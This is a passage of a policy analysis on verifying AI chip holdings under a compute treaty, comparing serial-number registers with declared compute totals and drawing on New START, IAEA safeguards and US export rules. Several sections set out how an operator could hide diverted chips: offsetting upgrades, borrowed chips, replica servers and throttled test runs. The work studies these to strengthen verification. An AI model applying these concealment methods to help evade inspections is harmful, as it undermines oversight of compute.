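The operator periodically counts everything in the area, sends the agency a list within 30 days, and compares the count with the book inventory. Changes made on the day of the count are treated as if they happened before it. This cut-off would be useful at a site where technicians swap 14 chips a day, including on inspection days.

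At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the IAEA expects some difference between the recorded and measured amounts because measurements are imprecise. At a facility where the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, it normally expects none. Chips are countable items, so the standard for chips should also be zero. Suppose the example site starts a quarter with 100,000 chips, adds 1,233 and removes 1,233. If staff then count 99,998, the two missing chips need an explanation. The IAEA treats a difference as an estimate of how much could have been diverted, not as proof of diversion. With a serial register, inspectors can also identify the two missing chips and detect substitutions, which a count would miss because the number of chips stays the same.

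The nuclear rules for shipments would also suit chips. Under these rules, the receiver first records the quantity that the sender declared. If it later measures a different quantity, it reports the difference separately and leaves the original figure unchanged. A repairer that received 95 chips from a shipment of 96 would record 96 and report one missing, so both sides would know that the chip had gone missing in transit.

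### Missiles with serial numbers

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is a closer precedent because it tracked individual weapons. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. Its predecessor, START I, had required unique identifiers only for missiles meant for mobile launchers, according to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. New START extended them to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered.

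*Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary written for the US Senate, describes how the treaty's system of identifiers worked. Each side put a non-repeating identifier on every missile and bomber, using whatever technology it liked, and could not change an identifier after reporting it. Each side supplied its full data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated all of it every six months. Between updates, it had five days to report a change. Even taking a missile out of its launcher for maintenance required a notice, because the missile and the launcher both became "non-deployed". During inspections, the other side could read the identifiers and check them against the database.

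The notice was a short form, which the US Department of Defense has published. It had fields for the type of weapon, the location, the identifiers, the date, the change in number and the new total, with space for a reason and references to earlier notices about the same events. Including the new total is a particularly good idea for chips. If a site reports removing 14 chips and now having 99,986, but the inspectorate's records show 99,987, one of them has missed something and they can look for it that week. A single form could hold several changes, so both halves of a swap could go on the same notice.

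The treaty also covered items that were temporarily elsewhere. When Russia sent a missile to its test range in Kazakhstan, it reported the movement, but the database still listed the missile at the base it had left. A chip sent out for repair could likewise stay on its home site's register, with a status showing where it is.

New START was more lenient than the MIRI draft about broken hardware. A weapon counted as eliminated if it was lost in an accident, damaged beyond repair, or too expensive to repair. That rule is reasonable for a wrecked bomber, but for chips it would make cheating easier, because a cheater could report a working chip as too expensive to repair.

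Under START I, the US Air Force kept more detail in its own database than it sent to the other side. The reporting guide *Administrative Tools* says that staff entered serial numbers to track weapons internally and that a central office removed them before sending the notices. A chip operator could similarly keep fault histories and rack positions to itself and send only the fields the treaty requires.

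New START expired in February 2026. Donald Trump wants a successor that includes China, but Beijing has been reluctant to join, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, so the system worked only while both governments wanted it to. A similar break would do more damage to a chip register because chips change so quickly. After three years without reports, failures alone would make about 14,000 of the example site's 100,000 lines wrong.

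### Why chips are harder to track than missiles

The example site has 125 times as many chips as New START allowed each side launchers and bombers, and the number of chips it replaces each year is more than six times that limit. The treaty's numbering system allowed each country 9,999 notices a year, so a separate notice for each of the site's 10,000 yearly changes would use up the numbers on the last day of the year. Worldwide, if 5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count failed each year, operators would remove about 2,800 chips a day.

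An ordinary warehouse database could easily handle these numbers, and reporting in batches would keep the number of messages small. It is much harder to replace the independent check that each side had on the other's missiles under New START. The treaty required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory so that the other side could watch with satellites. Satellites can't see which chips are in a box, so the inspectorate would have to rely on inspections and on reports from both ends of a shipment.

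### Clerical errors and missing identifiers

Even an honest operator will make mistakes. If staff recorded 1% of the 10,000 changes a year incorrectly (an assumption, not a measured rate), the example site would add about 100 errors annually. An error stays in the register until somebody finds it, while a stale entry disappears at the next update. With quarterly reports, the errors would be a small problem next to 616 stale entries, but with daily reports they would outnumber stale entries within two months.

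Many errors leave a recognisable pattern. If someone mistypes a digit, the register lists a chip that doesn't exist and omits a real one with a nearly identical serial number. If a technician enters a swap the wrong way round, the register shows the dead chip as installed and the new one as faulty, but both are still at the site. If someone forgets to record one half of a swap, the total is off by one, which the next notice would reveal if it included the new total.

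Bar-code scanners would prevent most typing errors. The operator can also use its management software to read the serial numbers of running chips every night and compare them with the register, so that it finds mistakes before an inspector does. The inspectorate can't treat this check as evidence, because the operator controls the software, and the check doesn't cover spares or chips that no longer start.

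Operators should be able to correct mistakes easily, but there should be a record of each correction. Under the IAEA system, the state puts corrections in a later report of the same type, and the agency keeps a record of every change to the data. Chip registers should follow the same practice. An inspectorate might reasonably treat errors that the operator reported first more leniently than those its own inspectors discovered, and a site with hardly any corrections over several years might deserve a closer look.

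Missing identifiers are a more serious weakness, because the MIRI draft requires serial numbers only "where available". If a site listed 500 H100s by type and quantity alone, the owner could swap any of them for another H100 without the register showing it. New START's approach would solve this by having the owner, or preferably the inspectorate, attach a new identifier to any chip without one. The exception would then end with the first 90-day update. Software also can't read the electronic number of a chip that won't start, so staff should record both that number and the one on the sticker when they install each chip. If a chip dies, they can then use its sticker to find its electronic number in the register.

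The permanent identity in the register should belong to the chip, ideally through a number in the silicon, with the board and server numbers as extra fields that may change. A repairer might move a working chip to a new board or put a new chip on an old one. If the identity belonged to the board, its number could stay in the register while a different chip did the computing, and the original chip could go elsewhere with no record. New START had a similar rule for missiles that were stored and moved in stages, under which the first stage counted as the missile and carried the permanent identifier. Where inspectors couldn't see the identifier because the missile was inside a canister or launcher, the owner displayed a copy on the outside or nearby. A sticker on the board could serve as that copy for a chip under a heat sink, as long as the repairer replaced the sticker and reported the change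 whenever they moved the chip. Inspectors would sometimes have to check the number in the chip itself, because the sticker's accuracy depends on the person who applied it.

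## Keeping a compute total current

A compute total needs far less bookkeeping than a register because like-for-like replacements don't change it. But agreeing on how to calculate the total is harder, and so is noticing when thousands of chips are moved without changing it.

### Calculating the figure

For each type of chip at a site, the operator multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of one chip, then adds up the results:

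site total = sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

Suppose the operator of the example site replaces the 25,000 H100s in one of its four halls with 25,000 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. An H100 counts as 989 TFLOP/s. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, treats 50,000 H100s as equal to 21,988 B200s, which puts a B200 at about 2,250 TFLOP/s. The new total is (75,000 × 989) + (25,000 × 2,250), or 130.4 million TFLOP/s, 32% more than before.

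A list attached to the agreement should give one peak speed for each chip model. Operators would then only have to count their chips, and couldn't choose the most convenient number from a datasheet. Real programs run well below peak speed, but the peak doesn't depend on what the site is doing that week.

Someone independent would have to rate new chip models. US export controls already include a similar check, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs those controls, set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, companies seeking case-by-case review of licences to sell certain AI chips to China or Macau have had to let an independent US laboratory confirm the performance of every shipment, including its TPP. The laboratory can test a sample, but it must choose the sample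 itself.

### Which chips count, and at what speed

Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, left out several details that a treaty would need. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, the order told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and "the amount of total computing power available". Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by network links of over 100 Gbit/s, and if it had a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

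The order didn't mention sparsity. It also left the precision of the operations unclear, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold therefore depended on which rating the owner used:

| Rating | TFLOP/s per H100 | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | 101,113 |
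| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 50,531 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 50,531 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,266 |

The example site, with 100,000 H100s, is about 1,100 chips short of the threshold under the first rating and far above it under the others.

The result can also depend on whether broken chips count. A site with 102,000 H100s has a 16-bit capacity of 1.009 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, just over the threshold. If 1% of its chips are under repair and the owner leaves them out, the figure falls to 0.999 × 10²⁰ and the site no longer has to report. The order's wording supports both approaches, because "theoretical maximum" suggests that every chip counts, while computing power "available" suggests that only working chips do.

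Chips in storage raise a similar problem. The example site might hold an estimated 5,000 spares (Section 2). If they counted, the site's 16-bit total would be 103.8 million TFLOP/s, above the threshold. The order would probably have excluded them, since stored chips aren't connected to a network.

BIS tried to settle some of these questions in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule specified performance "without sparsity" and counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations. It also raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so an owner couldn't avoid reporting by spreading a connected cluster over several buildings. But it didn't specify a precision, so the threshold could be either 101,113 or 50,531 H100s. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting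 Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the order behind it was revoked two months later.

A treaty should measure compute in 16-bit operations without sparsity, as the MIRI draft does. It should count every chip at its full rated speed, working or not, so that nobody can hide working chips by calling them broken. Operators should declare chips in servers separately from chips in storage, because dead chips awaiting supervised destruction would otherwise gradually inflate the total.

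### Why ordinary failures need no report

Suppose technicians at the example site remove each dead chip on the day it fails, and its replacement takes 14 days to arrive. At 13.7 failures a day, the servers are missing an average of about 192 chips, so the declared figure is 0.2% too high. If the site removed 1% of its chips a year, the gap would be 38 chips; at 9%, it would be 345. These gaps are all well below the thousand chips an inspectorate needs to worry about, so the operator doesn't have to report ordinary failures. A register of the same site would need about 10,000 changes a year.

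The gap is also fairly steady. If chips fail independently, it will be within about 27 chips of 192 on 95% of days. If the site keeps spares, technicians could fill an empty position the same day, and the gap would appear in the storage figure instead when the dead chips left for repair.

The argument depends on fast replacement. If replacements took 90 days, the site would be short 1,233 chips, or 1.2%, which is more than a quick prohibited training run would need. An operator with slow suppliers should therefore subtract its usual shortfall from the figure it declares, so that an unusual shortfall stands out.

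### When the operator should report

A treaty could use a tolerance band, which is how far the real total can move from the declared one before the operator has to report the change. For the example site, 0.5% would be reasonable. That is 500 H100s, which covers the normal gap even at the 9% failure rate but is only half of the thousand that matter.

A percentage limit wouldn't work for much larger sites. At a site with a million H100s, 0.5% would allow a gap of 5,000 chips. A flat limit of 500 would also fail if the operator declared the full million, because ordinary failures would leave the site about 1,900 short. But if the operator subtracted this usual gap from the declared total, a limit of 500 would be enough. With only random variation, the gap would stay within about 86 chips of its usual size on 95% of days, leaving room for a bad batch of chips.

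The bands at separate sites also add up. A state with 50 sites like the example could remove 400 extra chips from each, 20,000 in all, and might still keep every site inside its band. It should therefore also declare a national total. If failures are independent, chance would change the combined gap at the 50 sites by only about 190 chips either way, so the national band could be almost as narrow as the band for one site.

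Large changes need their own reports. An operator that plans to add or remove more than 500 H100-equivalents could give 14 days' notice, the period the MIRI draft sets for transfers. An operator that lost that many in a fire could report the loss within a day.

The third part is a fixed reporting date. Without one, the inspectorate couldn't tell an unchanged site from one whose operator had forgotten to report. The BIS proposal had four dates a year: 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice would have covered activities planned for the next six months. A company would have had 14 days after hearing from BIS to correct an incomplete notice. A company with nothing new to report could have sent a short statement saying so.

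A treaty could adopt most of these rules, with two changes. BIS would have let a company stop sending these statements after seven quarters in a row without any relevant activity. Under a treaty, operators should keep sending them, because a missing report is only suspicious if everyone has to file one. The operator should also give its actual total on each date, even if the total is still inside the band, and the inspectorate should measure the band from the total at its last inspection. If the band moved with each new declaration, an operator could remove 400 chips every quarter without replacing them and lose 1,600 in a year without ever leaving the band.

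### An upgrade that leaves the total unchanged

Now suppose the operator replaces 4,550 H100s with 2,000 B200s. The combined speed of these chips goes from 4,499,950 to 4,500,000 TFLOP/s, so the site's total rises by 50 TFLOP/s, about a twentieth of one H100's speed. This is far inside any tolerance band, so a trigger based on the change in the total would not go off.

The 4,550 H100s still work. The owner might have sold them, scrapped them, moved them to another declared site or put them in a secret data centre. The compute total gives an inspectorate no reason to ask which. On the assumptions in the MIRI calculation, these chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half days.

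The same substitution works for a whole hall. If the operator replaced 25,000 H100s with 10,989 B200s, the total would change by a quarter of one H100's compute, and the operator could move 25,000 working chips elsewhere. This would require no false statement, since the declared total would be correct before and after the swap.

An honest operator would rarely keep its capacity constant like this, because people usually upgrade to get more computing power. If it replaced the 4,550 H100s one for one with B200s, the total would rise by 5.7 million TFLOP/s, or 5.8%, and it would have to report the change. But the inspectorate couldn't tell from the new total whether the H100s had left the site, because adding 2,550 B200s in an empty room and removing nothing would have raised it by the same amount.

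The problem will get worse as chips improve, because fewer new chips will be needed to cover for each batch of old ones. The CSIS paper's figures imply that about 1,200 of NVIDIA's GB300s would have the same capacity as the 4,550 H100s. Old chips can still do harm after faster ones arrive, because the number of H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP stays the same.

### Reporting additions and removals

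The simplest remedy is to report gross changes instead of the net change. The operator would give the capacity that entered the site and the capacity that left it, even if the two cancelled out. It could also declare how many chips of each type it has. Suppose the upgrade takes place in a quarter when the site also replaces 1,233 failed chips with new ones:

| | H100s | B200s | Million TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
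| At the start | 100,000 | 0 | 98.90 |
| Added to replace failed chips | 1,233 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Added in the upgrade | 0 | 2,000 | 4.50 |
| Removed because of faults | −1,233 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Removed in the upgrade | −4,550 | 0 | −4.50 |
| At the end | 95,450 | 2,000 | 98.90 |

The net total is 98.90 million TFLOP/s at both the start and the end, so an inspectorate that received only that figure would see no change. With gross totals, it would see that 5.72 million TFLOP/s had left the site, nearly five times as much as in a quarter with only failures. The reporting trigger should therefore apply to additions and removals separately. The operator would then have had to give notice of the upgrade and say where the old chips were going.

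Gross totals can mislead an inspectorate that is trying to track chips between sites. Suppose an operator sells 4,550 H100s to another declared site and reports the sale as 4.5 million TFLOP/s. The buyer should report receiving the same amount. But if the H100s never arrived and the buyer got 2,000 new B200s from NVIDIA that quarter, it would report receiving almost exactly the same capacity, and the inspectorate might conclude that all the H100s had arrived.

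Counts by type would prevent that confusion. They would also reveal the upgrade without any gross reporting, since the example site would have 4,550 fewer H100s at the end of the quarter. But counts alone would not reveal exchanges of the same model. If the operator replaced 1,000 working H100s with new ones, it would still have 100,000, and the old chips could go anywhere.

The best version of a compute total would therefore include gross additions and removals for each type of chip, and where the removed chips went. It would still be short, like the six-line table above, although a site with more types of chip or several buyers would need more lines. A chip that left for repair and later came back would count as one removal and one addition, but a chip moved between halls would count as neither.

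An operator could still lie by leaving out both halves of an exchange. If the example site did not declare removing 4,550 H100s and adding 2,000 B200s, its accounts would still balance. The additions are easier to check because NVIDIA or a reseller has its own record of delivering the B200s. The inspectorate should ask suppliers to report deliveries by site and type, and compare them with what operators say they received. There may be no outside record of the removals, particularly if the chips went to a secret data centre. However, an undeclared delivery of 2,000 B200s would give the inspectorate good reason to count the site's H100s.

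The BIS proposal would have done little to keep a compute total current. It required companies to report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster, but not selling or dismantling one. That made sense for a government that wanted to know which companies could train large models, but a treaty also has to track hardware when its owner sells or dismantles it.

### Total compute in US export rules

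The United States came closest to using total compute on a large scale in January 2025, with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule gave 18 close allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and shut out embargoed countries such as China. Most other countries received an allocation measured in TPP. According to CSIS, each could have 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, which is about 790 million TPP. Companies from these countries could qualify for up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if they met strict security requirements.

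Because the rule used TPP, it didn't need a separate quota for each chip model. A country could use its allocation on H100s or on fewer, faster chips. A full allocation might have been anything from about 13,000 GB300s to nearly 50,000 H100s, so an inspector could not have worked out from the allocation alone how many chips to look for.

CSIS describes the limit of 49,901 H100s as an "installed base" cap, but also says that a country that had used it up could import no more chips until after 2027, which would be a different rule. If the cap applied to imports, a country that had bought 49,901 H100s and lost 5% of them to faults in a year couldn't replace the 2,495 that failed. If it applied to installed chips, the country could replace them, but someone would have to check that the old chips had really failed. Any treaty that limits total compute will have to choose between capping imports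 and capping installed chips, which is fairer to honest states but easier to abuse.

Small orders were another gap. A buyer could acquire up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence. The buyer had to notify BIS, but the purchase didn't count towards the country's allocation. Thirty such buyers could together have held 50,970 H100-equivalents, more than the allocation.

The framework also set limits as shares of a company's total. A US company with general approval to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company can exceed its limit in one country by removing chips in another. Suppose it has a million H100-equivalents, with 70,000 of them in Malaysia. If it retires old chips worth 50,000 H100-equivalents in Texas, Malaysia's share rises from 7% to 7.4%. A treaty that set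 ratios between countries would have the same problem, and would need a grace period for upgrades.

Nobody learned how well any of this would work, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later it still hadn't formally rescinded the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations but that the decision not to enforce it had suspended its licensing and reporting requirements. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the same situation.

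The government drafted a replacement rule that would have based export approval partly on how much computing power the buyer requested, according to PYMNTS. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in mid-March 2026. Some of the old framework's conditions survive in individual licences. For example, the administration said licences for certain Middle Eastern countries would come with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

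That appears to leave no general US rule in force that requires owners to report a site's total computing capacity. The January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau counts chips instead. An exporter must state how many units of a product it has shipped to customers in the United States, and certify that its shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half that number. This is gross reporting by type, but it covers only chips shipped, not chips retired. A chip that replaces a dead one in Shanghai therefore uses up as much of the limit as a chip that expands a data centre.

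*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that licence applications and export filings also show cumulative shipments, not what is currently at a site. If an exporter supplied the example site's first 100,000 H100s and then replaced 5,000 a year, its filings would show 110,000 after two years, although the site would still have only 100,000 in its servers.

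BIS does ask for more from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres with advance approval to receive controlled chips. Avellar and Grunewald say that these must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. That is the nearest current practice to declaring what a site holds, but the reports are infrequent enough that the example site would replace about 2,500 failed chips between them, and its operator could easily refit a hall.

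## What an inspection can detect under each system

A declaration can be up to date and still be false, so inspectors have to visit the site and compare it with the hardware. At the example site, they would have one number to check under a compute total and 100,000 lines under a serial register. With random sampling, they could check the register by examining only a few hundred chips.

### Sampling serial numbers

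Inspectors pick lines from the register at random and ask the operator to show them those chips. Suppose the register lists N chips and M of them are missing. Each check has a probability of 1 − M/N of finding the chip in place. If the inspectors make n checks, the probability p that they find at least one chip missing is:

p = 1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ

Baker turns this around to get the number of checks:

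n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

If 1,000 of the example site's 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors need 230 checks for a 90% chance of detecting at least one missing chip (log(0.1) ÷ log(0.99) = 229.1, rounded up). They need 299 for a 95% chance. The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice. If they avoid repeats, they need 229 checks instead of 230 for a 90% chance.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing. If 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need 22 checks at a site with 10,000 chips and 2,302 at a site with a million.

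Shavit has a longer version of the formula:

s ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))) × (Tm ÷ T)

Here s is the number of chips to check in each monitoring period of Tm days, and C is the number of chips the owner has. H is the size of the prohibited training run in FLOP, T is its length in days, and a is the number of FLOP one chip performs per day. The run therefore needs H ÷ (aT) chips, which corresponds to Baker's M.

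The exponential term accounts for the fact that Shavit's inspectors also look for misuse of chips that never left the building. Each chip saves a record of the model in its memory f times a day on average, at random moments. A chip that took part in a prohibited run may not have saved a record, so the term gives the probability that it did. With one record every ten days on average, and a run and a monitoring period of 30 days each, that probability is 95%, and the inspectors need 242 checks instead of 230.

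Both formulas depend on how many missing chips inspectors want to detect, and the right number depends on how often they visit. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in under 12 days, and 130 could complete it in 90 days. If inspectors came every 90 days and wanted a 90% chance of detecting that 130 chips were missing, they would have to check 1,771 chips per visit. If they came every 30 days, the state would need 390 chips to finish the run between visits, and 590 checks per visit would be enough. Either schedule requires about 7,200 checks a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, so the site might need seven or eight inspectors, compared with one for checking 230 chips a quarter.

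A state could also remove a thousand chips, finish the run and put them back. If inspectors visit once every 90 days, at a time the operator can't predict, the chance that they arrive during the 12 days while the chips are gone is 13%. If the operator knows the date, the chance is zero. Baker therefore recommends short-notice inspections at random times, and Ansari lists the lack of continuous monitoring as a limitation of physical inspections. Sampling is good at catching a state that keeps the chips, but to catch one that returns them, inspectors would need something like Shavit's saved records, because the returned chips would still hold evidence of the run.

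### Innocent misses

The analysis so far assumes that every missing chip was diverted, but technicians also remove chips that stay on the register until the next quarterly update. Halfway between updates, these chips make up about 0.6% of the example site's register, so 230 checks would find an average of 230 × 0.006 = 1.38 chips missing for this reason. If one missing chip were enough to trigger an alarm, 75% of inspections at an honest site would trigger one.

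The inspectorate therefore has to choose how many misses it will accept. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA's outside advisers recommend a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. The paper warns that frequent false alarms interrupt a plant's work and may lead its operators to ignore alarms or switch the system off.

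When misses are rare and independent, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k misses:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

λ is the average number of misses. It is 1.38 at an honest site. If the state has also diverted 1,000 chips, 1.6% of the lines are wrong, and λ is 230 × 0.016 = 3.68.

| Misses in 230 checks | Honest site | 1,000 chips diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3% |
| 1 | 35% | 9% |
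| 2 | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 11% | 21% |
| 4 or more | 5% | 50% |

To keep false alarms to about 5%, the inspectorate would have to wait for four misses before raising an alarm, and it would then catch the diversion only half the time. If it raised the alarm at three misses, it would catch 71% of diversions but accuse an honest site in 16% of inspections.

A larger sample helps. With 1,000 checks, the average number of misses is 6 at an honest site and 16 after the diversion. If the alarm is set at 11 or more misses, the Poisson probability of staying below it is 95.7% in the honest case and 7.7% after the diversion, so the false-alarm rate is about 4% and the chance of detection about 92%. This brings the inspectors back to roughly the performance they started with, but it takes more than four times the work.

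An alarm level of 11 misses is right only in the middle of the quarter. Just before an update, 1.2% of the register is stale, and an honest site would set off the alarm 65% of the time. Just after an update, hardly any lines are stale, so nearly all the misses would be diverted chips. Inspectors would find ten of those on average, and in 58% of cases they would find fewer than 11 misses and the alarm would not go off. The alarm level would have to change with the date of the visit and each site's failure rate.

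### Daily logs and traced chips

Removing the stale entries would be simpler. If the operator reports every day, only about seven entries are stale at any time, and 230 checks would turn up 0.016 innocent misses on average. The inspectorate could go back to treating one miss as an alarm, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection. Clerical errors would then be the main source of false alarms. If 100 wrong identifiers had built up in the register, about one in five inspections of an honest operator would include a miss.

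Inspectors could instead trace every missing chip. If chip 0001 isn't in its server, the operator shows them the record of the swap and the replacement in the same position, and the inspectors then find the old chip in the storeroom or ask the repairer to produce it. At an honest site, they would have one or two chips to trace per visit. They would raise an alarm only for a chip that nobody could account for, so 230 checks would again give a 90% chance of detection, provided the state had no convincing false explanation ready. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum time before shipping it on, so that an operator couldn't always claim to have just sent away the chips that inspectors asked for.

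Tracing matters most when a state diverts a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose it takes 20 chips from each of 50 sites like the one in the example. Shavit handles this kind of collusion by treating all the owners as one large owner. If inspectors check 230 chips at every site, they make 11,500 checks and have the usual 90% chance of selecting at least one diverted chip. But they would expect only 2.3 of the misses to be diverted chips. With quarterly updates there would also be about 69 innocent misses, and no alarm level could separate 69 misses from 71. Even with daily reports, more than half of honest inspection rounds would include a miss somewhere in the country, so inspectors would still need tracing, though they would have fewer misses to trace.

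### Looking behind the sticker

Sampling works only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake one. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, of servers that had already left for China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people who show them around, look for tampering with the stickers, and test whether the equipment works.

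At the example site, 600 to 700 real chips would be out of service at any moment, so a chip that fails the test isn't necessarily a fake. Inspectors would have to take it out and examine it, or send it to a laboratory.

Avellar and Grunewald also consider ways to check chips without visiting the site. They rate video inspections as less effective than visits, partly because an operator could stage them or generate the footage with AI. They rate random return requests highly. In these, the inspectorate tells the owner at short notice to send back particular chips, which the owner can't do if it no longer has them.

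They give the same rating to measuring how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. The inspectorate could test every running chip this way instead of a sample. But the method can't show which of two buildings in the same city a chip is in, and it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also requires each chip to prove its identity, so it suits a register of serial numbers much better than a declaration of total compute.

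### Checking a compute total

An inspectorate that has only a total could count the hardware, measure its power use, or make it do a calculation of known size.

Counting is the most reliable of these. If inspectors took one minute to open and check each of the example site's 12,500 servers, they would need 208 hours, or about three working days for a team of ten. They could also sample, by numbering the servers themselves and opening some at random. A state that wanted to hide the loss of 1,000 chips would do best to empty 125 servers, since taking one chip from each of 1,000 servers would leave far more servers with a gap. Those 125 are 1% of the servers, so inspectors would need to open 230.

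Routine failures cause less trouble in this kind of count than in a register with quarterly updates, because a like-for-like replacement fills the empty position. If replacements take 14 days to arrive, 0.2% of positions are empty at any time, so a random sample of 230 would include fewer than one empty position on average.

Inspectors checking a declared total count chips without identifying them, so an operator could hide missing H100s by borrowing others. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection as a known way to conceal a diversion. With a few days' warning, an operator could replace 1,000 missing H100s with chips from another of its sites, and the count would match the declaration. Under a register, the borrowed chips' serial numbers would not match those declared for the site. To counter borrowing under a total,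 the inspectorate would have to count several sites on the same day or ban transfers between them before an inspection. An operator could also get chips counted twice by moving them into rooms the inspectors had not yet reached. Baker proposes posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the building to prevent this.

Power use is easier to measure but less informative. The site's H100s can draw up to 70 megawatts, and a thousand of them account for only 0.7 megawatts. The site's consumption would vary by more than that as jobs started and stopped, because an idle chip uses much less electricity than a busy one. A high reading does set a minimum number of chips. If the chips are drawing 60 megawatts, there must be at least about 86,000 H100s, but inspectors have to know that the electricity is going to chips and not to cooling equipment or heaters.

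In a test run, inspectors would give every chip a calculation, divide the number of operations by the time taken, and compare the resulting speed with the declared one. This comes closest to measuring the total compute a site declares. But real programs run well below peak speed, so inspectors would have to assume what share of peak the site's chips reach. If they assumed 50% and the true share was 49%, their estimate would be off by 2%, or 2,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

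Comparing each test with the previous one would remove some of this error, because the site's efficiency should stay about the same. However, an operator planning to divert chips could run the first test slightly below full speed, then run later tests faster to make up for the missing chips. It could also send part of the work to chips elsewhere, so inspectors would have to cut the site's outside connections, which would interrupt the owner's jobs and every customer's.

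### What current sensors measure

Researchers have recently made good progress on measuring the electricity that individual chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work, either idling or inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The fitted model flagged anything that looked different from those recordings.

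Kimpson's model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was doing prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 bursts of training among permitted work, the model detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Two earlier studies that Kimpson cites trained their models on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Those models identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises that were not in their training data.

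Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When he added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold, the model stopped detecting one of the disguised runs entirely, with no indication that anything was wrong. He didn't test the method against an operator who adapted to the detector.

None of this measures capacity. Kimpson designed his model to use only the pattern of the current, not its size, and his probe detects changes in the current rather than its steady level. His method can help show whether a chip is training a model, but not how fast the chip is or how many others are in the building. An inspectorate could put a sensor on every declared chip, and the sensor would presumably show when someone unplugged the chip, although Kimpson didn't test that. But inspectors would first have to find and count the 100,000 chips, and they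 could record the serial numbers as they did so.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors, who have long had to work with imprecise measurements, call the gap between book and physical inventory "material unaccounted for" (MUF). If the example site starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents, adds 5,000 and removes 5,000, its book inventory is still 100,000. If a test run then measures 97,000, the MUF is 3,000.

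Whether a discrepancy is alarming depends on the measurement error. Among plants that process material in bulk, the IAEA puts the normal error in a year's accounts at 0.3% for those that make uranium fuel and 1% for those that separate plutonium from used fuel. Chips are countable items, for which the expected material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, but a test run measures them as if they were a bulk material.

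Assume a test run has a standard error of 2%, or 2,000 chips. The 2% is a round figure, as no one has measured the error for a data centre. To limit false alarms to 5%, the inspectorate should raise the alarm only if the shortfall is more than 1.645 standard errors, or 3,290 chips. The MUF of 3,000 would therefore pass. To have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm, the real loss must exceed that threshold by 1.28 standard errors, or 2,560 chips. The smallest loss the inspectorate can reliably detect is therefore about 2.9 standard errors, or 5,900 chips.

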